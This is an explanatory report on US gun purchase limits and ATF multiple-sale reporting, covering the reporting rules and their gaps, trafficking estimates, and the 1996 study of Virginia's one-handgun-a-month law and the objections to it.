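Some cities have tried to set their own limits. In 2006, Jersey City made it a crime for dealers in the city to sell anyone more than one handgun a month. A state judge voided the ordinance that December, partly because state law preempted local rules on the subject, according to NRA-ILA's *Jersey City Gun Ban Defeated!* (2006). The ordinance would have had little effect on an organised buyer, who could have driven to a shop in the next town.

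Los Angeles and neighbouring Inglewood limit buyers to one handgun a month, which is stricter than California's new allowance of three guns. A National Guard member and two gun-rights groups sued both cities in June 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *California Cities Challenged Over One-Gun-a-Month Purchase Rules*, 2026).

### Proposals for a national limit

Congress has never passed a purchase limit. In the late 1970s and early 1980s Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Peter Rodino, both Democrats, proposed one much stricter than any state's. Their bill would have let a person buy two handguns a year. Each buyer would also have needed a photo permit from the police and waited 21 days for each handgun. NRA-ILA objected that the bill was aimed at collectors and other honest owners rather than criminals. In 1999 Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Stop Gun Trafficking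 Act, a bill against bulk handgun purchases, which also failed.

The case for a national limit is stronger than the case for a limit in any single state. A trafficker can avoid Virginia's limit by recruiting buyers in North Carolina or Georgia, which have none. Under a national limit, he would face the same cap in every state and gain nothing by recruiting elsewhere.

Enforcing a national limit would require counting each buyer's purchases, but the United States has no national record of who buys guns. Congress could require permits, as Kennedy and Rodino proposed, or have dealers report each handgun purchase to a central system. Gun owners who fear a national register would resist either. Virginia's practice partly addresses that fear, because its police need the details of an ordinary purchase for only 30 days to apply the limit. Private sales would be harder to include because federal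 law doesn't require any record of them.

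## How do federal multiple-sale reports work, and do they expose traffickers?

Multiple-sale reports are the closest thing the United States has to a national count of handgun purchases, though they cover only people who buy several handguns from one dealer within days. ATF receives around half a million or more of these reports a year. They can help agents who already have another reason to look at a buyer, but on most plausible assumptions the great majority concern people who are not traffickers.

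### From a regulation to a statute

Multiple-sale reports for handguns began as a regulation, and Congress wrote them into the Gun Control Act when it amended the Act in 1986, according to ATF's *Supporting Statement for Report of Multiple Sale or Other Disposition* for the handgun form. This history explains why other ATF documents differ on the rule's age. ATF's public guide, *Reporting Multiple Firearms Sales or Other Dispositions*, attributes the rule to the Gun Control Act of 1968, while a 2024 filing about a similar form for rifles, which has the same title as the handgun filing, dates the handgun reports to 1975.

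The 1986 amendments also prohibited a federal registry of guns, gun owners or gun sales, but left multiple-sale reports in place as an exception. Under the U.S. Code's *Licensing* section (18 U.S.C. 923), dealers must keep sales records but only have to send them to the government when the section expressly requires it, as paragraph (g)(3) does for multiple handgun sales. The rule left out rifles and shotguns because, when Congress debated it in the 1970s, handguns seemed far more likely to reach criminals within the United States.

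### What the dealer files and who keeps it

A licensed business must file a report whenever it transfers two or more pistols or revolvers, in any combination, to one unlicensed person, either at one time or "during any five consecutive business days". This rule covers pawnbrokers, manufacturers and importers as well as ordinary gun shops. The report, Form 3310.4, identifies the buyer and lists each gun's maker, model, serial number and calibre. The business must send it by the close of business on the day of the sale that triggers the report.

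The dealer sends one copy of the report to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia and another to state or local police, and attaches a third to the buyer's Form 4473.

The police must destroy their copy, and any record of what was in it, within 20 days. They may not disclose it to anyone unless the law bars the buyer from having a gun, and every six months they must certify to the Attorney General that they have obeyed both rules. Dealers must keep their copy for at least five years. The statute doesn't limit how long ATF can keep its copy. ATF's policy was to delete a buyer's name after two years if nobody had traced the gun. *Firearms Data* (2016), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that ATF had not always deleted names on time.

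These rules make the police copy much less useful than ATF's. A local detective who receives a report in March has to destroy it before a second one arrives in May, so he can't tell from the forms that the same person keeps buying handguns in pairs. The police in South Carolina also couldn't have used their copy to warn Boston about the four pistols sold in Columbia in 2023, because the buyer had a clean record. Only ATF can combine reports from different months and states.

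The system also depends on dealers noticing that a sale is reportable. That is easy when a customer buys two pistols at once, but harder when he buys one on Tuesday and another on Friday from a different salesperson. Wally Nelson, a consultant to the gun industry's trade association, recommends a log of handgun buyers that one employee checks every day against the previous five business days. Nelson writes in *Timely Submission of Multiple Handgun Sales Reports* that late and missing reports are among the violations ATF inspectors find most often. Inspectors bring a list of the reports a dealer has filed and can compare it with the shop's sales records. But the law generally allows only one routine inspection in any 12 months, and by the time an inspector finds that a report is missing, it is too late for the report to serve as an early warning.

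### Which purchases escape

ATF tells dealers that a business day is any day on which their own shop is open, so the five-day window varies from shop to shop. At a shop open only at weekends, it runs from one Saturday to the Saturday two weeks later. At a shop open from Monday to Saturday, a window that starts on Monday ends on Friday, and a second handgun sold on Saturday falls outside it. ATF's *Reporting multiple sales or other disposition of pistols and revolvers*, the regulation on the reporting duty, includes the Monday-to-Saturday example. The table gives further examples, each for one buyer without a licence.

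| Purchase | Must a dealer report it? |
|---|---|
| Two handguns on the same day at one shop | Yes |
| One handgun on Monday and one on Friday at the same shop | Yes, by closing time on Friday |
| A third handgun there on the following Monday | Yes |
| One handgun on Monday and one on Saturday at a shop open Monday to Saturday | No |
| One handgun at each of two shops on the same day | No |
| One handgun and one rifle at the same shop | No |
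| Ten semiautomatic rifles at a shop in Georgia | No |
| Two handguns from a private owner | No |

The biggest gap in multiple-sale reporting is that it misses purchases spread across dealers. A person who buys one pistol from each of ten shops in an afternoon triggers no report, and ATF can't add the purchases together because it doesn't receive records of single sales.

Buyers can also avoid a report by spacing out their purchases. Someone who buys one handgun every Monday at a shop that opens five or more days a week stays outside the reporting window, unless a holiday closes the shop for a day. He could buy about 52 handguns a year from that shop without a report, whereas a limit of one in 30 days would hold him to about 12. Recruiting two people to buy one pistol each avoids a report as well.

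The regulation also excludes guns that a business returns to the person who brought them in, so a pawnbroker doesn't have to report a customer who redeems two pistols.

The reports still have some value despite these gaps. Many buyers, including some straw purchasers, still buy several handguns from one dealer at once because they don't know about the form or don't expect anyone to act on it. Spreading purchases across shops also takes time, and more salespeople may remember the buyer. But a trafficker who knows the reporting rule can avoid it more easily than he can avoid a purchase limit, because he doesn't have to recruit more buyers.

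### Rifles near the Mexican border

The handgun rule missed some of the trafficking to Mexico because criminal groups there also want rifles. Rifles made up about a third of the guns that Mexican authorities recovered and submitted for tracing in 2022 and 2023, compared with 11 per cent of guns traced in the United States. Until 2011, a dealer in Texas or Arizona could sell someone dozens of rifles at once without reporting the sale to ATF.

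In the 2010 *Review of ATF's Project Gunrunner*, the Justice Department's Inspector General concluded that the lack of reports on multiple sales of long guns hindered ATF, and recommended that the agency look for a way to require them. Project Gunrunner was ATF's campaign against gun trafficking to Mexico.

In August 2011, ATF began requiring dealers and pawnbrokers in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas to report anyone who acquires two or more of certain rifles within five business days. The rule covers semiautomatic rifles that take a detachable magazine and have a calibre greater than .22, including the common .223 and 5.56mm rifles. Dealers must send Form 3310.12 to ATF by the close of business, but local police do not get a copy.

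ATF did this without new legislation. Paragraph (g)(5) of the licensing statute lets the Attorney General send a letter requiring a business to submit information from records it already has to keep. Officials call these demand letters, and the rifle programme is known as Demand Letter 3.

Gun dealers and the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the industry's trade association, sued and lost in three federal appeals courts: the District of Columbia Circuit in *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. Jones* (2013), the Fifth Circuit in *10 Ring Precision v. Jones* (2013) and the Tenth Circuit in *Ron Peterson Firearms v. Jones* (2014). The challengers' best argument was that Congress had required multiple-sale reports only for handguns, so ATF could not add rifles by letter. The courts held that the demand-letter power was separate from that requirement and that its wording covered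 the request. The challengers also objected that the letter was a step towards a registry and that it reached shops hundreds of miles from the border. The courts replied that reports on some rifle sales in four states did not amount to a national registry, and that ATF could reasonably draw its line at state boundaries. None of the three rulings rested on the Second Amendment.

Congress would have to repeal the handgun reporting requirement, but the Attorney General can end the rifle requirement by notifying dealers in writing.

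The four states are a sensible place to collect rifle reports, though guns also reach Mexico from other states. According to ATF's *Firearm Commerce, Crime Guns, and the Southwest Border*, the four states supplied 76 per cent of the 18,205 guns that Mexican authorities recovered in 2022 and 2023 and that ATF traced to an American purchaser. Texas supplied 43 per cent. The rest came from places where dealers don't have to report bulk rifle purchases, including Oklahoma, Florida, Colorado and Nevada.

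### Why ATF added manufacturers

The 2011 letter went only to dealers and pawnbrokers. But licensed manufacturers can also sell guns to the public without a separate dealer's licence, and many are in practice gun shops. ATF concluded from sales and production data that manufacturers in the border states seemed to be dealing in guns rather than making them. Such a business could sell ten rifles to one person without filing the report required of a dealer.

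Manufacturers' share of the guns traced from Mexico rose from 4.8 per cent in 2017 to 13.3 per cent in 2023. In a June 2024 letter to licence holders, *New Reporting Requirement for Type 07 and Type 08*, ATF announced that manufacturers and importers in the four states would also have to report. The change took effect on 1 October 2024.

Some of the rise was probably displacement, meaning that traffickers moved to sellers whom the rule did not reach. But manufacturers were also selling many more guns overall. Their share of gun sales in the border states grew from 12.9 to 20.1 per cent over the same years. Their share of guns traced within the United States also roughly doubled, from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*, even though most of the country had no rifle reporting requirement.

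| Manufacturers' share of | 2017 | 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun sales in the four border states | 12.9% | 20.1% | 56% |
| Traced guns recovered in the United States | 4.7% | 9.1% | 94% |
| Traced guns recovered in Mexico | 4.8% | 13.3% | 177% |

The increase in Mexico was nearly twice as large as the increase at home, as one would expect if some buyers had sought out sellers who didn't report. But even in 2023, manufacturers supplied a smaller share of the guns traced from Mexico than of ordinary sales in the border states. The Mexican figures also include handguns, which manufacturers had to report all along. Measuring how much buying the rule displaced would require data on rifles alone, broken down by type of seller and starting before 2011.

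ATF also pointed out that rifles traced to manufacturers had an average time-to-crime of about 3.5 years, against 9.8 years for those traced to dealers and pawnbrokers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of licensed manufacturers grew by 54 per cent between 2017 and 2023, and rifles sold by a new business can't yet have a long time-to-crime.

The case for including importers was purely preventive. The number of rifles traced to them had risen only slightly, and those rifles tended to be old, but ATF thought traffickers would turn to importers once manufacturers had to report. A rule covering every kind of licensed seller from the start would have avoided this concern.

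### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Both kinds of multiple-sale report were still required in late 2026. A copy of ATF's answers to dealers, archived in July, still listed the rifle reports for all four kinds of business. Other parts of the federal tracing system have shrunk or may shrink.

In June 2025 ATF ended Demand Letter 2, a programme that had begun in February 2000. It required certain dealers to send ATF a list of the used guns they acquired, with each gun's make, model, serial number and acquisition date, but no customer's name. At first it applied to dealers who had at least ten guns traced in a year with a time-to-crime (the time between a gun's sale and its recovery by police) of three years or less. In 2018 the first Trump administration raised the threshold to 25 guns.

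Without the list, a trace normally misses the second sale when an owner sells a gun to a second shop and that shop resells it. With the list, ATF could match the serial number to the second shop and ask who bought the gun. ATF completed more than 190,000 traces this way between 2000 and 2021, including 17,396 in 2021, according to The Smoking Gun's *ATF Stops Monitoring Dealers Who Sell the Most Crime Guns*. Everytown, which opposed the change, runs the website.

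In *NSSF Confirms ATF Demand 2 Program is Ending* (2025), published in The Outdoor Wire, the NSSF welcomed the end of the programme and argued that campaigners used the list of dealers to "name-and-shame" shops that had obeyed the law. It gives the good example of the Washington police department, which was briefly the only licensed business in the city handling gun transfers and became subject to the programme itself. A shop can sell many guns that turn up in crimes simply because it sells many guns near a city. This is a reason not to publish the list, but ATF could still have kept the information for traces without treating the shops as culprits.

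In an October 2026 interview, ATF's director, Robert Cekada, took credit for ending the programme and described this as part of a move away from holding the industry accountable for what criminals do (Fedeli, 2026, *ATF Director Courts the Firearms Industry in Series of Interviews*).

Multiple-sale reports can partly fill the gap. If a pawnbroker sells two used pistols to one customer, the form records both serial numbers and the buyer's name, so ATF can find the resale if police later recover either gun. ATF gets no such record when a used pistol is sold singly. Used guns matter here because they tend to reach crime scenes sooner than new ones. From 2017 to 2021, 36 per cent of the used guns that ATF traced had a time-to-crime under one year, compared with 24 per cent of new ones.

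The second change, which ATF proposed in May 2026, would let dealers destroy sales records after 20 or 30 years instead of keeping them for as long as they stay in business. *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) would apply the same period to the records that closed dealers hand over to ATF, which now keeps them indefinitely. One aim is to calm fears that those records amount to a registry. ATF's *Modernize*, a page of pending rules updated on 16 November 2026, still listed the change as a proposal.

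The proposal would barely change multiple-sale reports. Dealers would still keep their copies for five years, and the text would add the rifle form to the handgun form. The proposal would harm the tracing of older guns, but not of recently trafficked ones, which by definition have a short time-to-crime. In the 2024 fiscal year, 49,920 successful traces relied on records more than 20 years old, and 29,377 on records more than 30 years old. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, also on Everytown's site, objects that ATF focuses on the falling percentage of such traces and neglects their number. She is right that the number is large, but these traces are mostly leads about individual crimes and have little to do with people who buy in bulk to resell.

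### Volume and traced guns

ATF must periodically justify its forms to the White House budget office, and those filings show how many reports it handles. In its 2019 *Supporting Statement*, ATF estimated 455,934 handgun reports a year, based on 2017 records. Its 2021 *Supporting Statement* gave 519,429, the average for 2018 to 2020. The 2024 figure, 648,653, is harder to interpret because the filing cites the same three years as the 2021 one. ATF probably updated the total and forgot to update the explanation. The rifle form adds only about 12,000 reports a year.

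Dealers spend about 162,000 hours filling in 648,653 forms, at 15 minutes each. ATF puts its own costs at about $1.9 million, or $3 a form, nearly all of it for clerical work. This figure is rough, because ATF gave the same clerical cost in all three filings although the number of forms rose by 42 per cent. It also seems to leave out the cost of agents who follow up the leads.

About one in ten traced guns comes from a multiple sale. In 2017 these guns made up 7.7 per cent of those that police recovered in the United States and ATF traced to a purchaser. The share peaked at 10 per cent in 2021 and was 9.5 per cent in 2023 (39,094 of 411,207 guns). It was slightly higher among guns recovered in Mexico in 2022 and 2023, at 11 per cent (2,077 of 18,205).

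Whether a tenth is a lot depends on what share of all guns sold come from multiple sales. ATF's minimum estimate for 2022 and 2023 is about 15.5 million gun sales a year, counting two handguns bought together as one sale. Each multiple-sale report covers at least two handguns, so 648,653 reports mean about 1.3 million guns a year. Adding the second handgun on each report to ATF's total puts multiple sales at around 8 per cent of all guns sold, close to their share of traced guns. On this crude comparison, a gun from a multiple sale is only slightly more likely than any other gun to be traced.

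The comparison is crude because it combines handguns and long guns, and because guns traced in 2023 were sold over several decades, when reports may have been less common. The criminologist Christopher Koper used a better method in *Crime Gun Risk Factors* (2007), a study for the National Institute of Justice. He followed handguns sold in the Baltimore area during the 1990s to see which ones police later recovered. Guns from multiple purchases made up about a quarter of the crime guns, and they were up to 64 per cent more likely to be recovered than guns sold singly.

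A multiple purchase is a modest risk factor. If police eventually recovered three of every 100 handguns sold singly, they would recover about five of every 100 sold in multiples, even at the top of Koper's range. Koper's study also covers only one metropolitan area three decades ago, when straw purchasers seem to have bought on a larger scale than they do now.

Time-to-crime figures suggest a stronger link between multiple sales and trafficking. Guns from multiple sales that police recovered in Mexico had a median time-to-crime of 2.1 years, compared with 6.0 years for other guns. The gap was narrower within the United States, where the median for guns traced from 2017 to 2021 was 782 days (2.1 years) for multiple sales and 1,115 days (3.1 years) for other guns.

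The reporting rules explain part of the difference in Mexico. Dealers filed no rifle reports before August 2011, so every rifle linked to a report has been sold since then, while the comparison group includes rifles sold in the 1980s and 1990s. The growth in handgun reports also makes guns from multiple sales newer on average. The domestic gap of 11 months is probably a better guide to the strength of the signal, though the growth in reports affects that figure too. All of these comparisons are limited by trace data, which cover only the guns that police choose to trace.

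### How many reports concern a trafficker?

ATF doesn't publish how many reports turned out to concern traffickers, but its trafficking cases allow a rough estimate. The calculation below covers 2017 to 2021 and relies on several assumptions.

In the cases they opened in those years, ATF agents linked 106,137 guns to straw purchasing or unlicensed dealing. This total is too high because some guns are counted under both headings. About 56 per cent of the guns that ATF sorted by type were handguns, which suggests a total of about 59,000 handguns. If traffickers bought half of these in reportable sales, at an average of three handguns per report, their purchases would have produced about 9,900 reports.

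Dealers filed about 2.5 million reports over the same five years, if 2021 was similar to the years just before it. So roughly one in 250 reports would have concerned a trafficker whom ATF went on to investigate.

Agents obviously don't find every trafficker. If they found the buyers of only one trafficked gun in ten, the true number of reports about traffickers would be ten times higher, or 4 per cent. In symbols, the share is

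*G* × *h* × *m* / (*k* × *d* × *R*)

where *G* is the number of guns in known cases, *h* the share that were handguns, *m* the share of those bought in reportable sales, *k* the number of handguns per report, *d* the share of trafficked guns that agents detect, and *R* the number of reports. With the figures above, this is 106,137 × 0.56 × 0.5 / (3 × 0.1 × 2,500,000), or about 0.04.

| Assumption | Reports that concern a trafficker |
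|---|---|
| Known cases only | 0.4%, or 1 in 250 |
| Agents detect one trafficked gun in ten | 4%, or 1 in 25 |
| Agents detect one in ten, and every gun was a handgun bought in a pair | 21%, or about 1 in 5 |

The last row is deliberately extreme because it treats every gun in these cases as a handgun from a reported sale of exactly two. Even on that assumption, which cannot be true, about four in five reports concern someone other than a trafficker. The detection rate is the weakest assumption, since nobody knows what share of trafficked guns agents find. If they found only one in 50, the middle estimate would rise from 4 to 20 per cent.

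Trace data can partly check these estimates. In 2023 ATF traced 39,094 guns from multiple sales. If each came from a different report, and if sales and recoveries were steady from year to year, 6 to 9 per cent of reports would eventually yield a traced gun, depending on which of ATF's totals one uses. Some of those guns were stolen from honest buyers or resold years later, so the share of reports that points to a trafficker is smaller. This fits the middle estimate better than the extreme one.

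On the middle estimate, an agent who visited 25 buyers because of their reports would meet one trafficker and 24 other buyers, such as collectors, couples buying a pair of pistols, and people taking advantage of a sale. With more than half a million reports a year, these visits would be a poor use of agents' time and an intrusion on the buyers. The reports can still be useful, but agents need a second reason to pick out a buyer.

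### Combining reports with other evidence

ATF said in its 2024 filing on the rifle form that staff enter the reports into the agency's tracing database, where every field division can see them. It said investigators review the reports daily alongside trace data, repeat purchases and previous recoveries of a buyer's guns.

A made-up example shows how much a second piece of evidence can help. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 reports concern traffickers. Suppose also that 30 per cent of those 4,000, but only 1 per cent of the other 96,000, name someone who earlier bought a gun that police have already recovered in a crime. Agents who looked only at reports with such a match would have 1,200 about traffickers and 960 about other people, so the chance that a report concerned a trafficker would rise from 4 to 56 per cent.

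The same filter would miss 2,800 of the 4,000 reports about traffickers, including all those from a first buying trip. It also works only after police have recovered and traced at least one gun. A straw purchaser who buys 12 pistols on his first visit would go unnoticed unless the size of the purchase drew attention. Agents can reasonably prioritize large orders, or orders for several copies of the same cheap pistol, because few collectors buy that way.

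The filing states that information from the reports "frequently results in criminal investigations", but it gives no number. In ATF's survey of trafficking cases, the share of investigations that began with a referral from a Crime Gun Intelligence Center, a unit that combines traces with ballistic evidence from shootings, rose from 13 per cent in 2017 to 33 per cent in 2021. Staff at these centres may consult multiple-sale reports, so the figures don't show how often a report was the first clue. The rise does suggest that agents increasingly start from a gun that somebody has already fired or police have seized, and work back to the buyer.

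A report used this way saves time even if nobody read it when it arrived. When police recover one pistol from a sale of six, ATF can identify the buyer and learn the serial numbers of the other five. Agents can then look for those guns and question the buyer while the leads are still recent.

This information helps only if agents act on it. In Operation Fast and Furious, which began in Phoenix in 2009, dealers told ATF about suspected straw purchasers who were buying rifles and pistols for Mexican traffickers. Agents didn't intervene because they hoped to build a case against the leaders. The Justice Department's Inspector General reported in *A Review of ATF's Operation Fast and Furious and Related Matters* (2012) that the suspects had bought more than 2,000 guns by the first indictments in January 2011, and that agents had seized only about 100 of them.

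## Did Virginia's limit reduce the flow of guns to other states?

Virginia's limit probably reduced the number of guns reaching the Northeast from the state in the first two years, although traffickers may have replaced many of them with guns from other southern states. Virginia's share of the guns recovered in New York and traced showed no clear change after Virginia repealed the limit in 2012 or reinstated it in 2020. But people with concealed-carry permits had been exempt since 2004, so those two changes are a test of a weaker law than the one passed in 1993.

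### The 1996 study

The main evidence comes from *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms*, a 1996 article by Weil and Knox in the Journal of the American Medical Association. They studied 14,606 guns that ATF had traced to dealers in the Southeast, to see whether Virginia supplied a smaller share of those bought after the limit took effect on 1 July 1993 than of those bought before. Guns from the other seven states in ATF's southeastern region (the Carolinas, Georgia, Florida, Alabama, Mississippi and Tennessee) served as the comparison group.

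Douglas Weil, the lead author, worked for the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, an affiliate of the lobbying group Handgun Control, Inc. The Center released a first version of the study in August 1995, while Virginia's legislature was considering repeal, and urged Congress to adopt a national limit. That version appears in full as an appendix to the Virginia State Crime Commission's *Study on Virginia's Law on Handgun Purchase Limits* (1996). Weil's employer had an interest in the result, but the study used ATF's records, and anyone can check the main calculation from the published counts.

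ATF's database covered about 295,000 guns, with records from September 1989 to March 1995. Only 19 per cent of the guns had both a purchase date and a trace date, so the sample could have been skewed. Weil and Knox checked this by comparing southeastern guns with and without a purchase date. Virginia's share was similar in the two groups, at 24 and 21 per cent.

| Where police recovered the gun | Southeastern guns | Virginia's share, bought before July 1993 | Virginia's share, bought later | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
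|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 14,606 | 27.0% | 19.0% | 0.64 (0.58–0.71) |
| Five north-eastern states | 4,088 | 34.8% | 15.5% | 0.34 (0.28–0.41) |
| New York | 2,991 | 38.2% | 15.3% | 0.29 (0.23–0.36) |
| New Jersey | 729 | 28.7% | 17.7% | 0.53 (0.35–0.80) |
| Massachusetts | 301 | 18.0% | 5.9% | 0.28 (0.08–0.94) |
| Connecticut | 53 | 34.1% | 33.3% | 0.96 (0.21–4.39) |

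The fifth north-eastern state, Rhode Island, had only 14 guns, too few to analyse.

An odds ratio compares two sets of odds, which here are the number of guns from Virginia divided by the number from the other seven states. Among guns recovered in the Northeast and bought before the limit, 1,103 came from Virginia and 2,066 from the other states, so the odds were 1,103 / 2,066, or 0.534. Among those bought afterwards, 142 came from Virginia and 777 from the other states, so the odds were 0.183. Dividing 0.183 by 0.534 gives an odds ratio of 0.34, where 1 would mean no change.

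The confidence interval shows how far chance could plausibly have moved the result. The intervals for the Northeast and New York are narrow and far below 1, so chance is very unlikely to explain those results. The Massachusetts interval only just excludes 1, and the Connecticut interval is compatible with a large fall, no change or a large rise.

An odds ratio of 0.34 means that the odds fell by 66 per cent. Virginia's share of the guns fell by a little over half, so the 1995 version overstates the change when it describes a 66 per cent fall in "likelihood". Its summary also reports a 57 per cent fall in the odds for New Jersey, which the Crime Commission repeated, but a ratio of 0.53 means a fall of 47 per cent.

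Weil and Knox did not highlight the change outside the Northeast, which can be calculated by subtracting the north-eastern guns from the national total in the published counts. Among guns recovered outside the Northeast, including in Virginia itself, Virginia's share fell only from 24.1 to 20.8 per cent, an odds ratio of 0.83. A general slump in Virginia's gun sales would have lowered its share by a similar amount everywhere. The share fell much more steeply in the Northeast, as one would expect if the limit had disrupted trafficking along Interstate 95.

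### Fewer guns, or more from elsewhere?

Virginia's share could have fallen because fewer guns left Virginia or because more came from the other seven states. Either change would lower the odds ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't show which one happened. The table below starts with 1,000 southeastern guns in the Northeast, divided between Virginia and the other seven states as they were before the limit, and shows three later situations that would each produce a ratio of 0.34.

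| | From Virginia | From the other seven states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 348 | 652 | 1,000 |
| Virginia's flow falls and nothing replaces it | 119 | 652 | 771 |
| Traffickers replace every lost Virginia gun with one from another southeastern state | 155 | 845 | 1,000 |
| Virginia's flow stays the same and the others' grows | 348 | 1,904 | 2,252 |

The last situation is hard to believe, because the flow from the other states would have had to nearly triple in under two years. A fall in Virginia's flow is much more likely. But the north-eastern states could have received 23 per cent fewer southeastern guns or exactly as many as before, and the study cannot be used to determine which.

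Weil and Knox acknowledged that further research would have to establish to what extent traffickers had moved to the next most attractive state. The Center also told the Crime Commission that the law did not necessarily reduce the number of guns used in crime, since criminal buyers had probably looked elsewhere. The Virginia State Police said multiple purchases had increased in Georgia since the limit began. This suggests at least some displacement, though the Commission's report contains no figures for Georgia.

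If traffickers simply bought their guns in other states instead, the law would still have been a partial success for Virginia, since Governor Wilder had wanted to end the state's reputation as a supplier. New York would have gained much less, perhaps only that its traffickers had to travel farther and pay more.

### Older and newer guns

Guns bought after the limit began had at most 21 months to turn up in the data, while a gun bought in 1990 could have taken four years or more. Every gun in the later group therefore had a short time-to-crime. Guns from Georgia or Florida had no more time than guns from Virginia, so this matters only if guns from Virginia typically reached criminals at a different speed from guns sold elsewhere in the region.

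If Virginia, even without a limit, supplied 40 per cent of the slow-moving southeastern guns in New York but only 20 per cent of the fast-moving ones, its share would look smaller among recently bought guns, and the study would overstate the limit's effect. If Virginia instead supplied a larger share of the fast-moving guns, the study would understate the effect. The second case seems more likely, because Virginia is the closest of the eight states to New York and people in Virginia were buying guns in bulk to resell quickly.

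A better comparison would have matched the two groups of guns by age. Weil and Knox could have compared guns bought in the 21 months before the limit, and recovered before it began, with guns bought in the 21 months after. The 1995 version doesn't report such a comparison. It does report that the results barely changed when Weil and Knox left out guns bought more than a year after the limit began, a check meant to rule out seasonal patterns.

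The age of the earlier guns is also uncertain. The 1995 version describes all 14,606 as bought since January 1985, but the abstract of the published article lists the earlier group as bought from September 1989. The trace records begin in that month, so the abstract may give tracing dates as purchase dates. If some of the guns were bought in 1985, the difference in age between the groups was even larger.

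### Blackman's objections

The study's main critic was Paul Blackman, research coordinator at the NRA's lobbying arm. He testified to the Crime Commission on behalf of Virginia's gun dealers in August 1995. He later argued in *The Uses And Limitations Of BATF Tracing Data* that trace data help detectives with individual cases but are worthless for judging policy.

Much of his argument is that ATF traced few guns and that police chose them oddly. New York City's police recovered 13,382 guns in the first nine months of 1992, sent 1,231 to ATF and got results for 824, or 6 per cent of those recovered. Most traces involved illegal possession rather than violence. Homicide investigations in New York led to only three guns traced to Virginia during a period with more than a thousand gun homicides there.

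These are good reasons to distrust the claim that 41 per cent of New York's crime guns came from Virginia, which rested on a sample of guns seized in 1991. They matter less for Weil and Knox, whose method works with an unrepresentative sample as long as any bias toward guns from Virginia over those from Georgia or Florida stays the same over time. They argued that it did, since police don't know where or when a gun was sold until ATF has traced it.

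Blackman's more serious objection is that some traces started from the dealer and not from a gun found on the street. When ATF investigated a Virginia shop and followed its customers to New York, the guns it seized there would trace back to Virginia. Blackman said ATF had concentrated on Virginia before 1993 and then moved its attention to other states, which would have reduced traces to Virginia without any change in trafficking. The Commission noted that he gave no documents or statistics to support this.

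He did have evidence about one shop, the Virginia Police Equipment Company. ATF investigated it, and its owners pleaded guilty in 1992. By one account, the shop supplied 27 per cent of the Virginia guns traced from New York City, while an ATF case report put its share at "the vast majority". If the shop supplied most of New York's Virginia guns, its owners' prosecution might explain the fall better than the limit does.

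In the New York figures, if 27 per cent of the Virginia guns from before the limit came from that shop, removing them changes the odds ratio from 0.29 to about 0.40. That is still a large effect, so the study's conclusion would hold. The effect would disappear only if the shop had supplied about 70 per cent of them, and the case report's phrase, taken literally, could mean a share that large. Looking only at guns bought between the guilty pleas and July 1993 would have helped to settle the matter.

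Sorting guns by purchase date partly protects the study against a change in ATF's priorities. If agents lost interest in Virginia in mid-1993, they should also have traced fewer Virginia guns bought before the limit. But ATF had probably traced most of those older guns while its interest was still high. Comparing older and newer guns traced in the same months would have been better.

Blackman also complained that nobody had checked whether the traced guns came from multiple purchases, the only purchases the limit was meant to stop. That would have been a more direct test. The study also combined handguns with rifles and shotguns, which the limit did not cover. Weil and Knox saw this as a reason to think they had underestimated the effect, and they may well have been right. But they could easily have tested the limit by comparing the two groups. If it worked, Virginia's share should have fallen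 for handguns and stayed about the same for rifles and shotguns.

His conclusion that nothing can be learned from trace data goes too far. He also suggested that out-of-state traces could come from people moving house with their guns. That might explain a small, steady flow of guns from Virginia to New York, but not a sudden fall among guns bought after July 1993. The possible biases he identified are a reason to treat the size of the effect as uncertain. But ATF's shift of attention could account for the entire fall only if it was large and well timed, and he never showed that it was.

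### Other laws that changed at about the same time

In February 1994, the federal Brady Act began requiring background checks and a waiting period for handgun sales by licensed dealers in states without their own system. Virginia was exempt from the waiting period because it already ran instant checks. Georgia was not due to introduce an instant check until 1996.

The Brady Act probably made Virginia's limit look less effective than it was. If the act's background checks made it harder to buy guns for resale in states such as Georgia, fewer guns from those states would have gone north, which would have pushed Virginia's share up, yet that share fell. In a study of the act, Jens Ludwig thought it might have reduced the flow of guns from dealers in newly covered states into the secondary market. Earlier research cited in *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* provides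 some evidence for this, finding that far fewer guns reached Chicago after the act from states that had not previously run checks.

Weil went on to argue in 1997 that the Brady Act disrupted trafficking. Blackman mocked the use of the same data to credit both that law and Virginia's limit, but the two claims are compatible because each law could have reduced the flow of guns from the states it affected.

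Other changes in Virginia's own laws are harder to rule out as an explanation. Weil and Knox looked for relevant legal changes in the region and found none, but the statute printed in the Crime Commission's report records several in Virginia. In 1993, along with the limit, the legislature raised a dealer's wilful breach of the sales rules from a misdemeanour to a felony. It also let the State Police keep records of multiple handgun purchases for 12 months instead of 30 days. These measures could have deterred careless dealers and straw purchasers even without a limit, and the study cannot separate their effects from the limit's.

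In 1994 the legislature added a mandatory five-year sentence for trafficking more than one gun, and generally made people wait 30 days after getting a first Virginia driving licence before they could use it to buy a gun. The waiting period closed a route that out-of-state traffickers had used. In March 1991, for example, a man from the Bronx drove to Virginia, got a licence without proving that he lived there, and bought five cheap pistols that he sold in New York.

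The 1994 changes probably do not explain the study's result. New Virginia laws normally take effect in July, so the check that excluded guns bought after the limit's first year also excluded most or all of those bought under the 1994 rules. Virginia's share had already fallen by then.

### The Crime Commission's inquiry

The legislature asked for its own assessment in 1995, after Delegate Clinton Miller introduced a bill to repeal the limit, arguing that it had not reduced trafficking. A House committee referred the question to the Virginia State Crime Commission, which advises the legislature. The commission's law enforcement subcommittee heard from the State Police, the Center and Blackman on 29 August.

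Traffickers evidently did not try to get their guns by applying for the certificate that lets a buyer exceed the limit. The State Police reported that they received 830 applications in the first two years, granted 763 and recorded the other 67 as denials. Sixty per cent of applicants were buying guns in a collector series. Of the 67 applications recorded as denials, 34 had an unacceptable reason for the purchase, 26 were withdrawn by the buyer, six were unnecessary, and only one involved a felony conviction.

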